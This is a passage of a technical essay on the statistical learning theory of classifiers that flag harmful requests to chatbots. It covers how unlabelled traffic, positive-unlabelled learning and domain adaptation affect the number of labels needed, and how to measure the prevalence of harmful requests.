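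These constants are not optimised, and a direct calculation shows a gap much sooner. A learner that knows from traffic which feature is common can use that feature if it matches every label, and otherwise use any rare feature. If the correct feature is rare, the common one matches m labels by chance with probability (1/2)^m, so four labels are enough for δ = 1/16. Without traffic, a rare feature matches four harmful examples by chance with probability at most 1/64⁴, so a million features produce at most about 0.06 coincidental matches on average. Thirteen random labels include at least four harmful examples about 95% of the time, which is enough to meet the same target. With a million features, traffic therefore reduces the labels needed from about 13 to 4. For each 64-fold increase in the number of features, the labels-only learner needs one more harmful example, or about two more labels.

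The VC dimension alone doesn't determine the size of the saving. The saving disappears for the class of all functions if the labels-only learner is allowed twice the error and twice the failure probability. It can be large for projections because the traffic shows that nearly all the classifiers are interchangeable. For linear classifiers, which are much closer to what developers use, Golovnev and colleagues call the size of the saving "wide open".

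### When unlabelled data changes the learning rate

Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, set a stricter standard. For a fixed set of possible problems, they compare the lowest worst-case excess error achievable with ℓ labelled and u(ℓ) unlabelled requests to the lowest achievable with the ℓ labelled requests alone. Excess error is the expected error above that of the best classifier in the class. Unlabelled data "helps" if, for some function u, the ratio of the first to the second tends to zero as ℓ grows. A constant-factor saving doesn't count, even if the factor is as large as d.

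Fixing u(ℓ) in advance resolves an apparent contradiction. Darnstädt and colleagues describe an unbounded version of projections, a class of infinite VC dimension that no learner can learn from labelled data alone. With enough unlabelled traffic, a learner needs only on the order of 1/ε² + log(1/δ)/ε labels. But the amount of traffic needed grows with the number of features, which has no upper limit, so no budget set in advance is always enough.

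Göpfert and colleagues prove that a fixed budget of unlabelled data can't make an unlearnable problem learnable. If a method succeeds with 1,000 labelled and 999,000 unlabelled requests, a learner with a million labelled requests could ignore 999,000 of the labels and run the same method. So if the error tends to zero with unlabelled data, it also tends to zero without it, given more labels. A similar argument applies when the labels-only error falls as a power of 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of labelled requests. The rate can then improve only if the number of unlabelled requests grows faster than in proportion to ℓ, so collecting a fixed number of them for every labelled one, even a thousand, is not enough.

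Göpfert and colleagues then construct a problem where the rate does improve. In moderation terms, suppose there are only two kinds of request, A and B, and reviewers call each kind benign with probability equal to its share of the traffic. If A makes up 60% of requests, reviewers call A benign 60% of the time and B benign 40% of the time. The best classifier marks the more common kind benign and the other harmful. A learner can find this classifier by counting requests, without any labels, and the learner's excess error is at most about 1/√(ℓ + u).

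With ℓ labels alone, the excess error is of order 1/√ℓ. Adding u = ℓ² unlabelled requests reduces it to order 1/ℓ, and adding u = ℓ⁴ reduces it to order 1/ℓ². If u grows exponentially with ℓ, the error shrinks exponentially too. Ignoring constants, 100 labels give an excess error of 10% alone and 1% with 10,000 unlabelled requests.

The example assumes that the more common kind is benign, and also that reviewers are almost evenly split on both kinds when A and B have nearly equal shares. Counting often misidentifies the more common kind in that case, but because reviewers are so divided, the mistake adds little error. If reviewers could agree strongly even when the shares are almost equal, then for any number of unlabelled requests, some shares would be so close to 50% that counting is little better than guessing, and the worst-case rate would return to 1/√ℓ.

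Göpfert and colleagues also construct a case where unlabelled data helps but labels are still needed. They draw half the requests from this two-kind problem and half from an ordinary realizable problem. With at least ℓ² unlabelled requests, the rate for the mixture improves from 1/√ℓ to 1/ℓ, and adding more traffic does not improve it further. An error of 1% then takes about 100 labels instead of 10,000, again ignoring constants. They call their examples artificial and leave open whether such conditions arise naturally.

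### Clusters, margins and compatibility

Practical methods assume some relation between the traffic and the labels. The cluster assumption is that requests in the same cluster mostly share a label. If it holds, a method can find the clusters from the traffic alone and needs labels only to identify which ones are harmful.

Suppose that traffic forms two clusters, one harmful and one benign, and that reviewers give the correct verdict 90% of the time. Very few labels can then be enough to identify the harmful cluster. Each label is a vote on which cluster is harmful, and the majority of 11 votes is wrong with probability 0.03%. The chance of a mistake shrinks exponentially with the number of labels. Mey and Loog point out that this exponential decrease depends on reviewers leaning clearly one way. If their verdicts are close to an even split, identifying the harmful cluster takes many more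 labels, and the rate can return to 1/√ℓ.

Many methods apply the cluster assumption by placing the boundary where there are few requests. Ben-David and colleagues show that this rule can fail even when each label has its own cluster. If the two labels' requests form bell curves of equal width that overlap enough, their sum has a single peak, and the best cut-off is at that peak, where requests are most common. If one curve is wider, the emptiest point can lie well to one side of the best cut-off. Choosing the emptiest point increases the error by about a quarter in one of their examples and doubles it in another. A learner that uses only labelled data would avoid these mistakes with a modest number of labels.

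The width of the gap between clusters, called the margin, also affects how much the traffic helps. *Unlabeled data* (Singh, Nowak and Zhu, 2008) explains that for any fixed margin, enough labelled requests make the traffic unnecessary. But when labels are limited, some problems have margins so small that learning from labels alone fails, while perfect knowledge of the clusters would give a small error.

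Göpfert and colleagues summarise when unlabelled data helps with a related problem, predicting a quantity that varies smoothly within each cluster. With ℓ labels, u unlabelled requests and k features, traffic helps if the margin is roughly between u^(−1/k) and ℓ^(−1/k). For 1,000 labels and a million unlabelled requests, that range is 0.001 to 0.03 with two features and 0.87 to 0.93 with 100, in units of the overall spread of the data. So with many features, having a thousand times more unlabelled than labelled requests makes little difference unless the requests have some simpler structure.

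*A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Balcan and Blum, 2009) expresses assumptions of this kind in a common form. The developer chooses a function χ(h, x) that measures, from 0 to 1, how compatible a classifier h is with an unlabelled request x. For a margin assumption, χ(h, x) could be 1 if x is farther than some distance from the boundary of h, and 0 otherwise. The average of 1 − χ(h, x) over the traffic is the classifier's "unlabeled error rate". The learner uses traffic to discard classifiers with a high unlabelled error rate, and uses labels to choose among the rest.

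Their simplest theorem covers a finite class H whose correct classifier is perfectly compatible with the traffic. Write H(ε) for the classifiers in H with an unlabelled error rate of at most ε. It is then enough to have

(1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(2/δ)) unlabelled requests and

(1/ε)(ln |H(ε)| + ln(2/δ)) labelled ones.

For example, suppose H contains 10³⁰ classifiers, of which 1,000 are compatible with the traffic. For an error of 1% with 95% confidence, about 7,300 unlabelled and 1,060 labelled requests are enough. The corresponding bound for labelled requests alone is about 7,200. If the traffic has no structure and all 10³⁰ classifiers are equally compatible, the unlabelled requests don't reduce this bound.

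If the assumption is wrong, the learner may discard every good classifier before it sees a label, and further labels can't bring them back. Ben-David and colleagues object that the framework offers no way to verify the assumption. Balcan and Blum respond by alternating between two lists during the search, one ordered by compatibility and one fixed in advance, so that a wrong assumption requires only a small number of extra labels.

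Co-training also fits the framework. It applies when each example has two parts, or "views", that are each enough to classify it, such as the words on a web page and the words in links to that page. A pair of classifiers, one for each view, is compatible with the traffic if the two usually agree. When the views are independent given the label, Balcan and Blum's algorithm learns linear classifiers to any desired accuracy from a single labelled example. A developer might treat a user's prompt and the model's reply as two views, but they are far from independent given the label, because the reply is about the same topic as the prompt. The two classifiers could agree on all the traffic by recognising chemistry rather than harm.

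### Do harmful requests meet these assumptions?

The cluster assumption is plausible for harmful traffic. People who want to do harm ask for particular things, copy jailbreak templates from one another, and retry the same prompt with small changes. If intent shapes the text in this way, harmful traffic may form clusters that a learner can find without labels.

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) links the usefulness of unlabelled data to whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. For example, a disease (the label) causes symptoms (the input), so data on symptoms alone may contain information about the disease. When the input causes the label, the distribution of inputs should contain no information about how the label depends on them. *Semi-Supervised Interpolation in an Anticausal Learning Scenario* (Janzing and Schölkopf,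 2015) concludes that unlabelled inputs "should be useless" in that case.

A harmful-request classifier predicts the verdict that reviewers reach by reading a request and applying a written policy, so the request is a cause of the label. Unlabelled data would be more likely to help if the classifier predicted the user's intent instead, because intent is a cause of the request.

No analysis of unlabelled traffic alone can reveal which moderation policy is in force. Fraud was not among the five top-level categories in OpenAI's 2022 moderation policy, but WildGuard's reviewers counted requests for help with fraud as harmful. If a company switched from OpenAI's policy to WildGuard's overnight, the correct label for many requests about scams would change, but users would keep sending the same requests until they noticed and reacted. The traffic would therefore be consistent with both policies.

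The number of random labels needed to distinguish two policies depends on how often they disagree, because the labels may miss every disputed request. If the policies disagree on 0.1% of requests, any learner needs about 2,300 random labels to get more than half of the disputed requests right with at most a 5% chance of failure, even if it knows the distribution of requests exactly. Göpfert and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, knowing the distribution doesn't improve the rate at which error falls as labels are added if reviewers' verdicts in even a small region of requests could lean slightly either way without any change in the traffic.

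This argument is weaker when the policy line runs between clusters. If requests to write scam messages form their own cluster, a few labels from it are enough to update the verdict on all of them. The difficulty is greatest when the line runs through a cluster. For example, a policy might allow users to ask how a scam works but forbid asking for a script to carry one out, and many requests fall somewhere in between. The boundary may then have to run through the densest part of the traffic, and only labels or the wording of the policy can show where.

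Unlabelled data can still help somewhat when the traffic contains no information about the policy. The two-fold saving for cut-offs and the larger saving for projections don't depend on any assumption about how labels relate to traffic. Mey and Loog explain that a classifier's error also depends on how common each request is, which the traffic shows. A learner can use this to decide which remaining uncertainties matter.

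### Pretraining as a use of unlabelled data

The largest saving in labels from unlabelled data probably comes from pretraining, which is already part of how most guard models are built. Developers usually start with a language model pretrained to predict text in a very large collection of documents, then fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on labelled requests. Pretraining counts as learning from unlabelled data because nobody marked these documents as harmful or benign under the developer's policy, though most of the data is not deployment traffic.

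A classifier trained from scratch would have to learn from labelled requests alone that "pistol" and "handgun" mean nearly the same thing, or that a request in French can mean the same as one in English. A pretrained model represents such requests in similar ways, so a label for one also affects the classifier's output on the others. In the shattered set, by contrast, one label has no bearing on the next.

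Pretraining also partly avoids the problem of the policy line. Documents contain explanations of what fraud is and why people object to it, as well as rules that forbid it. A pretrained model can therefore connect the words of a new policy to the requests it covers, which a learner that saw only a list of requests could not do.

VC bounds are little help in estimating this saving. The VC dimension d of a neural network is typically at least as large as its number of weights, so for a guard model with a billion weights and a target error ε of 1%, the term d/ε is at least 100 billion labels. That is more than a million times the 86,759 items in WildGuard's training set. The bound is correct, but it describes the hardest distribution for a learner that might have to fit any labelling the network can produce. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already encode much about language, and usually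 makes limited changes to them. It can easily reach only a small part of the labellings that count towards d, and ordinary requests are far from the hardest distribution.

Freezing the pretrained model and training only a linear classifier on its output reduces the VC dimension to a manageable 4,097 for 4,096 features. But a linear classifier on 4,096 random features of the text has the same VC dimension and would be far less accurate. The bounds limit how much less accurate the trained classifier is than the best one in its class, whereas pretraining mainly improves that best classifier. A guarantee that accounted for pretraining would need a measure of how well the learned features suit the policy, which the VC dimension d does not provide.

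If a company already uses a pretrained model, that model has learned general facts about language, so deployment traffic can reduce the labels needed only by teaching it something new. The traffic might teach it about forms of request that are rare in ordinary documents, such as the long prompts with worked examples that Markov and colleagues found at OpenAI.

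## Can deployment traffic stand in for labelled benign requests?

Deployment traffic can stand in for most labelled benign requests, because nearly all of it is benign. This only requires the prevalence of harmful requests, π, to be low, whereas the savings from clusters or margins depend on how requests are distributed. But measuring how many harmful requests a classifier misses takes a representative sample of them, which unlabelled traffic doesn't provide.

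### How rare harmful requests are

In 2022, Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI, and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, 0.05% would be about 1.3 million messages a day.

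The two sets of figures count different things, so they don't form a trend. The 2022 self-harm category covers text that graphically describes or supports self-harm, while the 2025 figure includes people in distress who may not be asking for anything harmful. OpenAI warns that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably. The share also depends on whether people or messages are counted. About 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is higher than the share of messages even though the definition used for people is narrower.

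Other rare categories have rates of the same order. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how conversations with language models can undermine users' own judgement, found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations. The prevalence of everything a moderation policy forbids would be higher than any of these figures, because a policy has many categories. The examples below use 0.1% as a round number.

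### What the flag rate reveals

Overall error is a poor measure when harm is this rare, because a classifier that flags nothing has an error of π. With π = 0.1%, a classifier that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.2% of benign ones has an error of 0.21%, so it looks twice as bad as one that flags nothing. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their annotators. Because nearly every sample was benign, the annotators could agree with the auditors almost perfectly. So for each category, they instead audited ten samples that annotators had labelled as undesired and ten to which the model gave a probability above 50%.

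It is more informative to separate the two kinds of mistake. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign requests that it flags. The share of all traffic that it flags is then

f = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR.

A developer can measure f without any labels by running the classifier on traffic and counting. Since the term π·TPR can't be negative,

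FPR ≤ f/(1 − π).

Suppose a classifier flags 1,200 of a million randomly chosen requests, so f = 0.12%. If π = 0.1%, the false positive rate is at most 0.1201%. The developer doesn't need to know π precisely, because even a prevalence of 1% would raise the limit only to 0.1212%. Chance adds little uncertainty, since another random million requests would typically produce between about 1,130 and 1,270 flags.

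Counting every flag as a mistake overstates the false positive rate by at most π, the share of requests that are harmful. If π is 0.1% and the classifier flags 2% of traffic, its false positive rate is between 1.9% and 2.0%, which is precise enough for most developers. The range is wider relative to the rate when f, the share of requests flagged, is close to π. If the classifier flags 1,200 of a million requests and 1,000 of the million are harmful, at least 200 flags must be false, so the false positive rate is between 0.02% and 0.12%.

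The flag rate in this example is consistent with any recall from 0 to 100%, because the 1,200 flagged requests could include all 1,000 harmful requests or none of them. Collecting more unlabelled requests would not narrow this range.

Reviewing the flagged requests measures the classifier's precision but not its recall. If reviewers find that 600 of the 1,200 are harmful, precision is 50%, but the developer still doesn't know how many of the 998,800 unflagged requests are harmful. To estimate that, reviewers have to label a random sample of them. If they label 10,000 and find none harmful, the developer can be 95% confident that the classifier missed no more than about 300, which puts recall at about 67% or higher. With a sample of only 1,000, that limit rises to about 3,000, and recall could be as low as 17%.

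The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had a Claude model search about 133 million contractor exchanges for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, or about nine for every million exchanges. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The search raised very few false alarms, but reading flagged transcripts can't reveal what it missed.

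### Measuring prevalence

The simplest way to measure π is to label a random sample of traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) shows that 100,000 samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of something that occurs at a rate of 0.003%. Estimating the rate to within 10% of its true value, with 95% confidence, takes a sample containing about 384 harmful requests. At a prevalence of 0.05%, that means labelling about 770,000 requests.

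Most companies wouldn't pay people to do this, so they use language models as graders. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) sampled ChatGPT conversations uniformly and had a GPT-5 model grade them for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by the assistant. The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total. The same method could measure harmful requests from users.

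Another way to reduce the number of labels needed is to sample suspicious items more often and then correct for it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. Each day the system draws a sample in which an item's chance of selection depends on its views and on a risk score from an existing classifier. To estimate prevalence, it divides each labelled item's contribution by that item's chance of selection, so an item ten times as likely to be sampled counts a tenth as much. The score therefore affects which items get labelled without biasing the estimate. For three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

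Finding more harmful requests in the sample doesn't always make the estimate more precise. Suppose a million requests include 500 harmful ones, of which 300 are among the 10,000 with the highest risk scores and 200 are scattered among the other 990,000. With 10,000 labels placed at random, reviewers would find about five harmful requests. With 5,000 labels in each group, they would find about 151, but only one of those would come from the low-scoring group, and it would count for 198 requests. Finding none or two there would change the total estimate from about 500 to 300 or 700. The typical error is about 200 requests, only slightly better than the 224 for random sampling. If only 20 harmful requests had low scores, the typical error would fall to about 70. The gain therefore depends on how much the existing classifier misses, which the developer doesn't know. Dobi and colleagues also caution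 that when violations are very rare, a few heavily weighted items can disproportionately affect a day's estimate.

Mistakes by the grader can matter more than chance. Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly marks 0.1% of benign ones. At a true prevalence of 0.05%, it would mark 0.145% of traffic as harmful, almost three times too many. Dobi and colleagues describe a standard correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, which solves the flag-rate equation for π:

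π = (f − FPR)/(TPR − FPR),

where f is now the share that the grader marks as harmful. With the right error rates, this recovers 0.05%. But a developer who checks the grader on 1,000 benign requests should expect about one false positive, and could easily see none or two. The corrected prevalence would then be 0.16% or a negative number. This is one task for which traffic can't replace labelled benign requests, because the false positive rate has to be known to within a small fraction of π.

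### Learning from harmful labels and traffic

Positive–unlabelled (PU) learning trains a classifier on labelled examples of one class, called the positive class, and an unlabelled mixture of both classes. Here the positive class is harmful requests. The simplest version treats all the traffic as benign and trains the classifier to separate it from the labelled harmful requests. This penalises the classifier for flagging harmful requests in the traffic, but a developer who knows π, the fraction of traffic that is harmful, can correct for that.

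Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, build on a correction from earlier work. Write FNR for the false negative rate, which is 1 − TPR. The overall error is π·FNR + (1 − π)·FPR. By the flag-rate equation, the second term equals f − π(1 − FNR), so

error = 2π·FNR + f − π.

The formula can be computed without labelled benign requests. In the example with 1,200 flags in a million requests, suppose the developer also has 1,000 labelled harmful requests and the classifier flags 800 of them. The FNR is then 20%, and with π = 0.1% the error is 0.04% + 0.12% − 0.10% = 0.06%. The classifier therefore misses about 200 harmful requests in every million and wrongly flags about 400 benign ones.

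Niu and colleagues compare this method with ordinary training on labelled requests of both kinds. With n₊ labelled harmful, n₋ labelled benign and nᵤ unlabelled requests, the error bound they prove for PU learning is the tighter one if

π/√n₊ + 1/√nᵤ < (1 − π)/√n₋.

When π = 0.1% and the learner has 1,000 labelled harmful requests, a million unlabelled requests give as good a bound as about 938,000 labelled benign ones. An unlabelled request is then almost as useful as one that a reviewer has confirmed to be benign. If half of all traffic were harmful, the same million would give only as good a bound as about 885 labelled benign requests, because the learner would have to subtract a large harmful share that it had estimated from only 1,000 examples.

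This comparison is between upper bounds, which may not match the actual errors, although experiments by Niu and colleagues agreed well with it. The bounds are also loose when harm is rare. Ignoring constant factors, 1/√nᵤ falls to a tenth of π only with 100 million unlabelled requests, though ChatGPT receives that many in less than an hour.

Deployment traffic can't stand in for labelled harmful requests. In *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) prove that in the realizable case, a learner needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε labelled harmful examples in the worst case, however much traffic it has. Ordinary learning with both harmful and benign labels needs the same order of labelled examples.

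The developer doesn't need to know π if the problem is realizable. For this case, Liu and colleagues proposed in 2002 to choose, from the classifiers that flag every labelled harmful request, the one that flags the least traffic. For a score with an unknown cut-off, this means placing the cut-off at the lowest score of any labelled harmful request.

Without realizability, not knowing π can leave the learner unable to tell which classifier is best. Suppose that 2,000 of every million requests are nearly identical and that all the labelled harmful examples look like them. All 2,000 might be harmful, or only 500 might be, with the other 1,500 coming from, say, novelists whose requests look the same. A classifier that minimises overall error should flag the group in the first case but not in the second, yet the learner's data are the same in both. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that when π is unknown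 and below one half, the best general guarantee is an error of (1 − π)/π times that of the best classifier in the class. At π = 0.1% that factor is 999, so if the best classifier has an error of 0.01%, the guaranteed error is about 10%, which is too high to be useful.

*VLMGuard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method that uses no labelled harmful requests for training. Its experiments simulated traffic by mixing public collections of benign and malicious prompts for models that read both images and text. The method finds the directions in which a model's internal representations of the prompts vary most, and gives high scores to prompts that lie far out along those directions. It then trains a classifier to recognise the high-scoring prompts. When 0.5% of the unlabelled prompts were malicious, AUROC on one test set was 92%, meaning that a random malicious prompt had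 a 92% chance of scoring higher than a random benign one. At 0.1%, the unlabelled set contained only one malicious prompt, and AUROC was still 88%.

A classifier can't learn much about malice from one malicious prompt, so the method must have learned mostly from the benign prompts. This is good evidence that unlabelled traffic can replace labelled benign requests. The method still needed some labels, since Fang and colleagues used 100 labelled examples to choose its settings. It also relies on malicious prompts being unusual, so it might miss harmful requests in ordinary wording.

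### When red-team prompts miss a type of harm

The PU error formula assumes that the labelled harmful examples are a random sample of the harmful traffic. Otherwise, the share the classifier misses doesn't estimate FNR. Mansouri and Ben-David call this assumption "selected completely at random" and cite a 2008 paper by Elkan and Noto for it. Red-team prompts are unlikely to satisfy the assumption because they reflect what testers thought of trying.

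For example, suppose a million requests include 600 for phishing emails and 400 for help with harassing someone. The red-team prompts cover only phishing. Classifier A catches 95% of the phishing requests and none of the harassment requests, while classifier B catches 95% of both. Each wrongly flags 100 benign requests. Both have an FNR of 5% on the red-team prompts, and the developer correctly believes that π = 0.1%.

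| Per million requests | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing requests caught, of 600 | 570 | 570 |
| Harassment requests caught, of 400 | 0 | 380 |
| Benign requests flagged | 100 | 100 |
| All flags | 670 | 1,050 |
| True number of errors | 530 | 150 |
| Errors estimated by the PU formula | −230 | 150 |

The formula ranks A above B, although A makes more than three times as many errors. Each harassment request that B catches raises its flag rate, and no labelled example offsets the increase. Training on this estimate would therefore teach a classifier not to flag harassment.

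The negative number is a warning that something is wrong, but a common refinement hides it. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo et al., 2017) introduced this refinement, which stops the estimated contribution of false positives from falling below zero, as it can by chance when a flexible model overfits its training data. With this floor, the estimate for A becomes 50 errors per million, which looks plausible but is less than a tenth of the true number, and A still beats B.

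In the realizable case, under-representing some types of harm in the labelled set does less damage than leaving them out. Mansouri and Ben-David express the imbalance as a ratio r. If harassment makes up 40% of harmful traffic but only 4% of the labelled examples, r is 0.1. The number of labelled harmful examples needed rises by a factor of 1/r, which is ten in this case and grows without limit as r approaches zero. If the labelled set may also include kinds of harmful requests that users never send, their lower bound on the total number of labelled and unlabelled examples grows exponentially with the number of features.

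Harmful requests that an earlier classifier flagged are also a biased sample, because they exclude the ones it missed. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a similar bias in safe examples in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*. They found that 39% to 58% of alarms were false in monitors that raise an alarm when an AI agent seems to act unsafely. To help reviewers find the false alarms, they used PU learning with "safe" as the positive class. Their labelled examples were records of safe behaviour that had raised no alarm, but the safe records they wanted to find had all raised one.

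Yan and colleagues adjusted the labelled examples to look more like alarms and reduced the penalty for treating an alarm as safe. Reviewers who checked the top 5% of the resulting ranking would find a third more false alarms than with the best of the eight existing PU methods tested. The new method's average precision, a score for the whole ranking, was 0.64, while a random order would score between 0.39 and 0.58, depending on the monitor and dataset. So correcting for a known selection bias helps, but the ranking was still far from perfect. Yan and colleagues also knew what caused the bias, whereas a developer usually has no description of what red-teamers overlooked.

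### Rare harm and the lower bound

When nearly all traffic is benign, assuming "benign" by default keeps a learner's overall error from exceeding π, but it doesn't avoid the worst-case lower bound for errors well below π. Reaching those errors takes more random labels as harm gets rarer. The following derivation is not in Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz's paper, but it uses the same shattered-set argument with different probabilities.

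Take d inputs that the hypothesis class shatters. One is a common benign request with probability 1 − π. The other d − 1 are rare requests that share the remaining probability π equally, and a fair coin toss decides whether each is harmful. Prevalence is therefore at most π, and π/2 on average. All m random labels miss a given rare request with probability (1 − π/(d − 1))^m, and the learner then has to guess. However much unlabelled traffic it has, its expected error is therefore at least

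(π/2) · (1 − π/(d − 1))^m.

Flagging nothing has an average error of π/2. To get down to π/10, the learner needs labels for about 80% of the rare requests, which takes

m ≈ (d − 1)/π × ln 5

random labels. For a linear classifier on 1,024 features, d is 1,025. With π = 0.1%, each rare request makes up about one in a million, and the learner needs about 1.65 million labels. The table includes the two rates that Markov and colleagues reported as further values of π. Costs assume one verdict a minute at $18 an hour.

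| Share of traffic that is rare requests (π) | Random labels needed for an expected error of π/10 | Harmful requests among them, on average | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 165,000 | 824 | $49,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.65 million | 824 | $494,000 |
| 0.04% | 4.12 million | 824 | $1.24 million |
| 0.017% | 9.69 million | 824 | $2.91 million |

The number of harmful examples is the same in every row. If half of the rare requests are harmful, a developer who already had 824 random draws from the harmful traffic could flag those requests, mark everything else benign, and reach the same expected error without labelling anything else. At π = 0.1%, the developer needs the other 1.65 million or so labels only to find those examples by random search. Unlabelled traffic can remove the need to label benign requests for their own sake, but the developer can't tell from it which requests are harmful.

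## Which assumptions behind the bounds fail for harmful requests?

Three assumptions behind the bounds fail for harmful requests: that some classifier in the class makes no errors, that training prompts and traffic come from one distribution, and that requests are independent of one another and of the classifier. A guarantee still holds without the first assumption, but it requires more labels. If either of the other two fails, the guarantee may no longer apply to the traffic the classifier receives.

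### Disagreement over labels

Realizability fails when reviewers label the same text differently. Markov and colleagues call the boundaries between their categories "inherently subjective". For example, "I will kill you" counts as violence under OpenAI's 2022 policy but might be acceptable in fiction. Clear instructions reduce disagreement, but Google found that even its own policy experts sometimes differ.

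The correct label can also depend on who is asking. Suppose that 100 users send the same question about the maximum dose of a painkiller, and 20 of them intend harm. If "harmful" means that the user intends harm, a classifier that reads only the text must treat all 100 alike, so it makes at least 20 errors. More labels can't reduce that number, but more context, such as each user's earlier messages, could. The problem doesn't arise if the policy defines harm by the text alone.

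Without realizability, the ε in the worst-case bound becomes ε², as explained earlier. For a linear classifier on 1,024 features to come within one percentage point of the best possible error with 95% confidence, (d + log(1/δ))/ε² gives about 10.3 million labels, compared with 103,000 in the realizable case. Both figures ignore constants. The ratio between them is 1/ε, so it grows as the target gets stricter.

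The increase is much smaller when harm is rare. A classifier that flags nothing has an error of π, so the best classifier's error, ν, is at most π. Two classifiers with errors of about ν disagree on at most 2ν of requests, and only those requests affect the comparison. With m labels, the chance variation in the measured difference between their errors is about √(2ν/m). Reducing this to ε takes about 2ν/ε² labels. If ν is 0.1% and ε is 0.01%, that is 200,000 labels, whereas 1/ε² would be 100 million.

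Unlabelled traffic doesn't remove the 1/ε² factor from the number of labels needed. Ben-David and colleagues proved that learning a cut-off takes on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² labels even if the learner knows the distribution of scores exactly, as long as that distribution is smooth. If the harmful requests may fall in up to k separate ranges of scores, the number is of order (2k + ln(1/δ))/ε². In both cases, a learner without unlabelled traffic needs at most a constant factor more labels. Lu conjectured in a 2009 thesis, *Fundamental Limitations of Semi-Supervised Learning*, that the difference is at most a constant factor for every hypothesis class.

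A strong form of the cluster assumption, in which all requests in each of k clusters have the same best verdict, allows a larger reduction in labels. Ben-David and colleagues showed that a learner with traffic still needs at least on the order of (k + ln(1/δ))/ε² labels, while a learner without traffic needs at most on the order of (kn + ln(1/δ))/ε² for n features. With 1,024 features, traffic could reduce the number of labels by a factor of up to about 1,000, but that number would still grow as 1/ε². The faster rates that Göpfert and colleagues found apply only if a request's frequency is informative about its label.

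### Training prompts that differ from traffic

Developers often train on red-team or synthetic prompts and then apply the classifier to user requests. The theory of domain adaptation covers this case. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, call the training distribution the source, S, and the distribution where the classifier will be used the target, T. They proved that for every classifier h,

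err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + D/2 + λ.

D is the divergence between the two distributions. To find D/2, take any two classifiers in the class, compare how often they disagree on source prompts with how often they disagree on traffic, and use the pair for which the difference is largest. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that a single classifier can have on the two distributions:

λ = min over h of [err_S(h) + err_T(h)].

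The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves this minimum. On traffic, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most D/2 higher on traffic than on source prompts. On source prompts, it is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

The developer can estimate D from unlabelled traffic by marking source prompts 0 and traffic 1, then training a classifier to tell them apart. This requires no verdicts about harm. If the class includes "all benign" and one of its classifiers can correctly identify 95% of each group, D/2 is at least 90 percentage points.

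The estimate needs a lot of data, though. With u unlabelled examples from each distribution, the bound includes an allowance for chance of

4√((2d ln(2u) + ln(2/δ))/u).

For 1,024 features and 95% confidence, this is 69 percentage points with a million examples from each distribution and about 2.7 points with a billion. A large chatbot receives a billion requests in less than a day, but red teams do not write that many prompts.

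The bound is also uninformative when harmful prompts are much more common in the training set than in traffic. Half the prompts in a training set like Reflex-Guard's are harmful. If π = 0.1%, a classifier that makes no errors on either the training set or traffic disagrees with one that flags nothing on half of the training prompts but only 0.1% of traffic. D/2 is therefore at least 49.9 points. Giving the harmful training prompts less weight removes this difference, but the total bound must still be below 0.1% to show that a classifier makes fewer errors than flagging nothing. Comparing only the harmful training prompts with the harmful traffic would be more useful, but the developer would first have to find the harmful traffic.

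λ is a separate problem because it depends on the labels in both distributions. Suppose testers write chemistry questions that count as harmful because of how the testers made them, while similar questions make up 0.3% of traffic and are harmless homework. If the classifier can't tell the two groups apart, and the questions make up at least 0.3% of the training prompts, λ is at least 0.3%, or three times the prevalence of harm. Unlabelled traffic shows that users ask about chemistry but not whether the testers' labels apply to them. In the extreme case, two distributions could contain identical requests with opposite labels. D would then be 0 and λ would be 100%.

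With enough labelled traffic, the source prompts become unnecessary. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives a threshold of about d/A² labelled requests from traffic, beyond which the bound is lowest if the learner ignores the source prompts. Here A is D/2 plus the allowance for chance plus λ. For 1,024 features, the threshold is about 102,500 labels if A is 10% and 11,400 if A is 30%. Markov and colleagues saw a similar pattern at OpenAI. Public datasets helped them start training, but adding such data could make the classifier worse once they had enough properly labelled examples. Synthetic prompts improved results for rare categories, but a noisy batch twice the size of the labelled training set made results worse.

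### When unlabelled traffic helps with a change of source

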